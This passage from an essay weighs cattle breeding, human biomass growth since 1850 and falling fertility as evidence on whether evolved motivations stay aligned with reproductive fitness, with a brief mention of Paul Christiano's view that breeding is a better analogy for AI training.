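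Effective population size takes account of the whole genome. It is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of breeding, that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. If *M* males and *F* females breed, and other conditions are ideal, it is

*N*ₑ = 4*MF* ÷ (*M* + *F*)

When females vastly outnumber males, the effective population size is close to 4*M*, where *M* is the number of breeding males. If 15 bulls fathered all the calves of 9 million cows, the effective size would be about 60, and doubling the number of cows would hardly change it.

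Actual estimates of effective population size are similar. Makanjuola (2020) reports 43 to 66 for North American Holsteins, and Scientific American gives a figure below 50 for the US dairy herd of more than 9 million cows, most of them Holsteins. At about 650 kg each, 50 cows would weigh about 33 tonnes, while 9 million weigh almost 6 million tonnes, more than a quarter as much as all the world's wild land mammals.

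Holsteins in other countries show the same pattern. *Estimating Linkage Disequilibrium and Effective Population Size Across Generations in Holstein Cattle* (Salehi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2025) analysed DNA from 2,127 cows in eight countries. In a small population, few ancestors contribute to each generation, so gene versions at different places on a chromosome tend to occur together. The strength of that association gives an estimate of effective size. The estimates ranged from 74 in one French sample to 171 in Poland. Salehi and colleagues attribute the steep decline to these levels to the heavy use of a few superior bulls, though the decline has slowed in the last ten generations. Some samples were small, with only 23 cows from Sweden.

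They also list earlier estimates for other livestock, shown here beside each animal's share of mammal biomass.

| Animal | Share of mammal biomass | Effective size of populations studied |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 38% | 33–153 (dairy) |
| Buffalo | 6% | 43–212 |
| Sheep | 4% | 197–838 |
| Goats | 3% | 243–593 |
| Pigs | 3% | 21–72 |

Each estimate covers a particular breed or population, so the whole species is more varied. *Y-chromosome genetic diversity of Bos indicus cattle* (Ganguly, Jeevan and colleagues, 2020) reports a high diversity of male lines among 301 bulls from native Indian cattle populations. Holsteins are an extreme case, but they are also the world's leading dairy breed, found in more than 150 countries according to *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis*. Their total weight is large, but most of their genes are copies from a small number of animals, so most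 of the bulls alive in 1950 gained little genetically from the breed's success.

### Success that the animals' drives did not steer

Breeders decide which Holstein genes spread, and they choose mainly by expected profit. A computer ranks bulls by "lifetime net merit", the average amount a farmer can expect to earn from one bull's offspring compared with another's. WNYC's *Most U.S. Dairy Cows Are Descended From Just 2 Bulls* describes farmers choosing from an online catalogue, which predicted that the daughters of a bull named Frazzled would produce 2,150 pounds more milk than those of an average bull. Another bull has well over 250,000 daughters.

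A dairy bull's reproductive success depends largely on how much milk his daughters give, though he produces none himself. A stronger sex drive or a greater ability to fight off rivals would not get him more descendants. A bull named Carlin-M Ivanhoe Bell had more than 80,000 offspring, yet his male line has almost vanished. He and his father carried genes for lethal conditions, and semen companies culled many of their male descendants after calves began to die.

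A breed can prosper even as its mating drives and fertility decline. Holstein pregnancy rates fell from 35–40% in the 1960s to 24% by 2000. Milk production per cow has risen from about 5,300 pounds a year in 1950 to more than 23,000. A wild population whose fertility fell this far might have shrunk, but a farmer can inseminate a cow again if she fails to conceive.

Cattle therefore show that a species can have high biomass without having drives that track fitness. A biomass total doesn't show whether a species' members reproduce because of their own wants or because someone else feeds them and arranges their breeding.

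The animals' own drives played some part. Cattle still have to eat and grow, and early herders presumably killed or lost the animals that were hardest to handle. Chad Dechow, a geneticist who worked on the study of male lines, used preserved semen from two bulls unrelated to Chief or Elevation to breed calves that were slightly less docile than modern Holsteins. But docility helped cattle multiply because it suited people. If farmers stopped wanting milk and beef, docile cattle would leave far fewer descendants.

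### The reply that cattle are a by-product

A reader commenting on Cannell's essay discounted cattle because people breed them for food, and was right about the history. Cattle could not have reached 420 Mt without people, so they aren't an independent example of a species that succeeded regardless of its drives. On this account, they are one effect of human success.

The reply, however, counts only the weight that a species achieved by its own efforts, and a writer who adopts that standard should apply it consistently. They can't dismiss cattle when cattle outweigh humans and then include them to reach 95%. An optimist who gives this reply can claim only 36% of mammal biomass for humans, or 86% if livestock are left out of the total.

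Being a by-product of human success is also the wrong test for whether a species counts towards it. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a set of papers, describes a proposed definition of domestication that covers every organism whose evolution people have significantly altered, from cats to rats and body lice. City rats are as much a by-product of human success as cattle are. But nobody chooses which rats mate, and they have multiplied despite people's efforts to kill them, in large part because of their own hunger, caution and fertility.

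What separates cattle from rats is control over breeding. Stated that way, the reply succeeds in separating humans from cattle, since no other species decides which people have children. It removes one alternative explanation for human numbers, but it doesn't establish that evolved wants are the right one. People have also depended on crops, tools and knowledge that earlier generations passed on, and the optimist needs to show how much of the growth the wants themselves explain. (See "Whether evolved motivations produced the growth in human biomass".)

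### Breeding as a rival analogy

Some writers on AI think breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the most important difference between natural selection and machine learning is that developers can deliberately shape training. He thought that humans carefully bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expected this to stop working eventually, but plausibly only at abilities far beyond those of people today.

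Dairy breeding provides evidence for both sides. Breeders selected for milk and got more of it, but they also unintentionally caused lower fertility and hidden genetic defects. They later corrected some of these mistakes. Bull rankings now account for the health of offspring, and companies removed the Ivanhoe line's defects once they had identified them. This removal became possible only after several generations of inbreeding, because the defects appeared only in calves that inherited a faulty copy of the gene from both parents.

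## Whether evolved motivations produced the growth in human biomass

Most of the growth in human biomass has happened since 1850, in about seven or eight generations. People's main wants have probably changed very little in that time, while their methods of getting food and avoiding disease have changed almost completely.

### More people and heavier people

The Weizmann Institute reports that human biomass has increased by "roughly 700%" since 1850, which makes it about eight times what it was. Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, attributes this rise, from about 50 Mt to 420 Mt, to population growth from about 1.2 billion to more than 8 billion and a roughly 30% increase in average body weight.

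These totals imply the following averages:

1850: 50 Mt ÷ 1.2 billion people ≈ 42 kg

today: 420 Mt ÷ 8 billion people ≈ 52.5 kg

The population is 6.7 times as large and the average person 1.26 times as heavy, which together give a factor of 8.4. (With the 54 kg that Rosenberg and colleagues use for the average person today, the increase in weight is closer to 30%.)

Population growth has added much more to human biomass than the increase in body weight has. If people still averaged 42 kg, 8 billion of them would weigh about 333 Mt. Heavier bodies add another 87 Mt, which is more than all the world's wild mammals weigh. Without population growth, however, the same gain in body weight would have added only 13 Mt to the 1850 total.

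Average weight has risen partly because children are a smaller share of the population than in 1850, when lives were shorter and women had more children. *The weight of nations* (Walpole, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2012) puts the average adult at 62 kg in 2005. If adults also averaged 62 kg in 1850, children under 15 averaged 25 kg at both dates, and their share of the population fell from 36% to 25%, the change in ages alone would have raised average weight by 8%, from 48.7 kg to 52.8 kg. With these assumed figures, taller and heavier bodies would account for the remaining 20% or so.

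Height matters more than one might expect. *The effect of bigger human bodies on the future global calorie requirements* calculates the average weight of a group of adults as

average weight = average BMI × (average height² + variance of height)

where BMI, the body-mass index, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Because the formula squares height, adults who are 5% taller weigh about 10% more at the same BMI. Better childhood nutrition can therefore add a lot to human biomass without making anyone fat.

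### Excess weight

Overeating is a useful test of biomass as a measure of evolutionary success. It raises human biomass, but it satisfies a desire that pessimists cite as an example of one that no longer reliably promotes fitness.

Walpole and colleagues estimated how much of the world's adult biomass in 2005 was excess weight, meaning weight above what a person would have at a BMI of 25. The excess was 15 Mt, about 5% of the adult total of 287 Mt and equal to the weight of 242 million average adults. Weight above a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity, came to 3.5 Mt. North America had 6% of the world's people but 34% of this weight.

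These figures are probably too low for today. BMI was already rising in every region, and Walpole and colleagues left out children. They also assumed that BMI is spread symmetrically around the average, whereas many real populations include a small number of very heavy people.

If every country had the same pattern of BMI as the United States, adult human biomass would rise by an estimated 58 Mt, nearly the weight of all wild mammals. Measured by biomass, this would be a considerable evolutionary success, although nobody would have any more descendants. If excess weight makes it harder to have children, fitness would fall as biomass rose.

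According to Walpole and colleagues, the food energy needed to maintain people's excess weight in 2005 could have supported 111 million more adults of average size.

Obesity explains only a small part of the growth in human biomass. Without 15 Mt of excess weight, human biomass would still have grown about eightfold, from 50 Mt to 405 Mt. Even so, obesity is a good reason to count people rather than weigh them.

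### Why the population grew

If there were about 5 million people 12,000 years ago and 1.2 billion in 1850, the population grew by an average of less than 0.05% a year. Since 1850 it has grown by about 1.1% a year, more than 20 times as fast. Evolved motivations that stayed the same throughout can't by themselves explain why growth sped up.

A formula in Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, a review of research on falling death and birth rates, helps to identify what changed. If birth and death rates at each age stay constant and nobody migrates, a population eventually grows at a yearly rate of about

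*r* = ln(*f* × *s* × *B*) ÷ *T*

where *f* is the share of babies who are girls (about 0.49), *s* is the chance that a girl survives to the average age of motherhood, *B* is the number of births per woman and *T* is the length of a generation in years. Suppose women have five children each and a generation lasts 28 years. If 41% of girls survive to motherhood, the population stays the same size. If 95% survive and women still have five children, it grows by 3% a year and doubles every 23 years.

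The human population grew largely because survival improved. In Sweden, which has kept national records of births and deaths since 1749, the death rate fell throughout the 19th century, but the birth rate did not begin to fall until late in the century. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that births per woman have fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today. The world population more than tripled over the same period, so the increase did not come from people wanting, or having, larger families.

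According to Vogl, researchers now agree on the main causes of the fall in deaths. In Europe and North America, higher incomes and better nutrition may have started it. Public health measures brought large improvements in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and medicine has brought more since the mid-20th century. In poorer countries, these changes came much closer together, mostly after the Second World War.

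The growing population also needed more food. Our World in Data attributes the growth in human and livestock biomass to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and land cleared for livestock. Together these added a great deal to the energy that wild ecosystems had supplied.

Synthetic fertiliser is probably the clearest case. Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't use the nitrogen in the air. In the early 20th century, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed an industrial process for turning it into ammonia. The process now runs mainly on natural gas and coal. Smil estimated that it fed about 40% of the people alive around 2000. If the share is the same today, it supports about 170 Mt of human biomass, almost three times the weight of all wild mammals. Some of these people could have been fed without it if farmers had cleared more land or people had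 eaten less meat, but the population probably could not have reached 8 billion on manure and crop rotation.

### Motives or a windfall

An optimist can accept this history and argue that evolved motivations caused all of it. Parents boil water and vaccinate their children out of love. Scientists work long hours out of curiosity and a desire for status. People readily copy those who are doing well, so a useful technique can spread across the world in a few decades.

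The fall in child deaths is the best evidence that evolved motivations produced the growth in human biomass. Parents in 1750 could do little about smallpox, but parents today can prevent many of the diseases that used to kill children. Greater power has made parents' love for their children more effective at keeping descendants alive. That love differs in this respect from the taste for sweetness, which fits the pessimists' expectation that wants will stop promoting fitness as people become more powerful.

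The other reading is that people came upon a huge windfall, and almost any animal would have multiplied in their place. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which had plenty of lichen and no wolves. By 1963 there were about 6,000, a 200-fold increase in under 20 years and much faster growth than humans have ever had. Then a severe winter struck the herd, which had overgrazed the island, and by 1966 only 42 were left. The herd had grown because of the lichen, not because its motivations were better than those of reindeer elsewhere.

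Unlike the reindeer, people had to invent the means of using their windfall. Coal lay in the ground for some 300 million years before anyone burned it in a steam engine. So even if the growth came from a windfall, human abilities deserve a large part of the credit, and abilities are different from motives. Chimpanzee mothers are devoted to their young, and male chimpanzees compete intensely for status, but chimpanzees cannot build up knowledge over hundreds of generations. The gap between human and chimpanzee numbers is therefore good evidence of what intelligence and culture can do, but much weaker evidence that human wants are especially well matched to reproduction.

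Curiosity, ambition and money all plausibly played a part in developing the Haber-Bosch process for making fertiliser, which Germany also used to make explosives during the First World War. This history fits the optimistic reading, in which ordinary human wants led to an invention that fed billions. It also fits the other reading, because Haber's and Bosch's own descendants gained no more from the process than anyone else's, and someone who wanted only prestige could have done the same work. The benefit to human numbers was therefore a side effect of what the chemists were pursuing.

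Evolved motivations were necessary for the growth, since a species indifferent to its young would have died out long before it could use coal. Their contribution is easiest to judge from what people do once food is plentiful and most children survive. If people wanted descendants above all, they would use much of the surplus to raise more children.

People have mostly had fewer children rather than more, though part of the fall in births is consistent with wanting descendants. A woman who has three children and loses none leaves as many survivors as one who has six and loses three. Vogl concludes that falling child mortality led to fewer births but not to fewer surviving children. Families have since shrunk more than lower mortality can explain, which he attributes to economic changes and the spread of new ideas about children. The human tendency to copy others has helped spread both vaccination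 and the two-child family.

Contraception may be less important here than pessimists often assume. In Vogl's account, modern methods helped couples have the number of children they wanted, but access alone did not lower birth rates across whole populations. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives birth control more weight, allowing for a delay between its invention and its real availability. If Vogl is right, the pill is a poor parallel to sucralose, because the main change was in how many children people wanted. This doesn't help the optimist much, because a desire for children that weakens as people grow richer and better informed is also no longer aligned with fitness.

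### Births fall long before biomass does

In countries where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay constant. A population can keep growing for decades after births fall below that level, because earlier growth left it with many young people who have yet to have children. Demographers call this population momentum.

In an imaginary country, everyone lives through three stages of 27 years each. The country has 40 million young people, 30 million middle-aged people and 20 million old people. The young average 40 kg and everyone else 62 kg. Births now drop to 10% below replacement and stay there, so each generation is 10% smaller than the one before.

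| Years after births drop | Young (millions) | Middle (millions) | Old (millions) | Population (millions) | Biomass (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 4.7 |
| 27 | 36 | 40 | 30 | 106 | 5.8 |
| 54 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 108 | 6.0 |
| 81 | 29 | 32 | 36 | 98 | 5.4 |
| 108 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 88 | 4.9 |

The population is still larger after 54 years than after 27, although births have been below replacement level the whole time. Biomass takes even longer to fall, because an ageing population has fewer children and more adults, who are heavier. After 108 years there are fewer people than at the start, but they weigh more.

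The same delay occurred in China, where births per woman fell below 2.1 more than 30 years ago but deaths have outnumbered births only in the last few years.

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the division's flagship report in October 2026, is the most widely used forecast. It puts births at 2.3 per woman and projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Population momentum accounts for 79% of the projected growth up to 2054.

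The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's population forecast is too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their estimate that the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to replace its population, because more children die in poor countries, and that the actual rate is already at or below this level. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. This is a good reason to expect the UN to lower its next forecast, though those countries may not be typical.

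At today's average weight of 54 kg, 9 billion people would weigh about 486 Mt and 10.3 billion about 556 Mt, compared with roughly 430 Mt now. Human biomass will probably keep growing for at least another 30 years under either forecast, even if people are already having too few children to replace themselves.

Human biomass could keep rising after the population peaks. The UN expects the population to fall by only about 1% between the mid-2080s and 2100, from 10.3 to 10.2 billion. An increase of half a kilogram in average body weight would offset that decline, and ageing alone might raise it that much, since people over 65 should outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s.

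Once population momentum runs out, however, the decline could be as fast as the rise. With 1.5 births per woman and 30-year generations, Vogl's formula gives a fall of about 1.1% a year, the same as the average rate of growth since 1850. The population would halve every 62 years. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that unless fertility returns to replacement level, the population will have exceeded 2 billion for only about 400 years, "a brief spike in history". Four-fifths of all human births, past and future, would already have happened.

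### What future data could show

Both readings predict that human biomass will rise over the next few decades, so the rise will not help to choose between them. The number of children people have over their lifetimes is much more informative. If evolved wants reliably lead to reproduction, this number should recover to replacement or above where people are prosperous and can choose.

Birth rates in a single year can mislead, because they fall when women postpone having children and recover when those women have them later. Geruso and Spears therefore follow women born in the same period until the end of their childbearing years. Where lifetime births have fallen to low levels, they have not rebounded. Government incentives can change the annual figures without much effect on lifetime totals. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial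 year, but its annual rate fell from 1.24 births per woman in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025.

A recovery could also come from families that have many children, if those children grow up to have large families themselves. This is the last of Cannell's safeguards, and several researchers have argued that it makes long-term growth almost inevitable. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that it doesn't. In the simplest version of their model, a high-fertility group shrinks if

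*p* × *F* < 1

where *F* is the number of daughters per woman in the group and *p* is the chance that a daughter adopts her mother's pattern. If women in the group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters also want large families, *p* × *F* is 0.96, and the group slowly declines.

Arenberg and colleagues give a fuller example with the same two numbers, in which some daughters from small families also choose large ones. The population still shrinks, but only by about 1% per generation, and it would grow if 82% rather than 80% of the daughters in the high-fertility group followed their mothers' pattern. So growth is not guaranteed, but a group could restore it by retaining slightly more of its children.

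So far there is little sign of this. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries and found that the number of children they had by age 30 fell in all but two. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, including those with the largest families. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but lifetime births fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

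These trends currently favour the windfall reading. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and found downward country-specific trends in 219, none of which was levelling off. They write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". However, birth rates have been this low across most of the world for only a few decades, and nobody has yet observed how several generations of population decline affect people's wish for children. A lasting recovery in birth rates among women with money, contraception and other attractive ways to spend their lives would be strong evidence for the optimist.

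A decline in human numbers would damage the optimist's claim much more if food remained plentiful than if famine or a fuel shortage caused it. A decline caused by such shortages would show that the windfall had run out, but even a species that cared only about descendants would shrink in those conditions.

A recovery led by high-fertility families would be harder to interpret. If it happened because a stronger inherited desire for children had spread through the population, selection would have corrected human wants over several generations. That would support Cannell's view that evolution has safeguards against failure, but it would also mean that the wants people have now were not enough.
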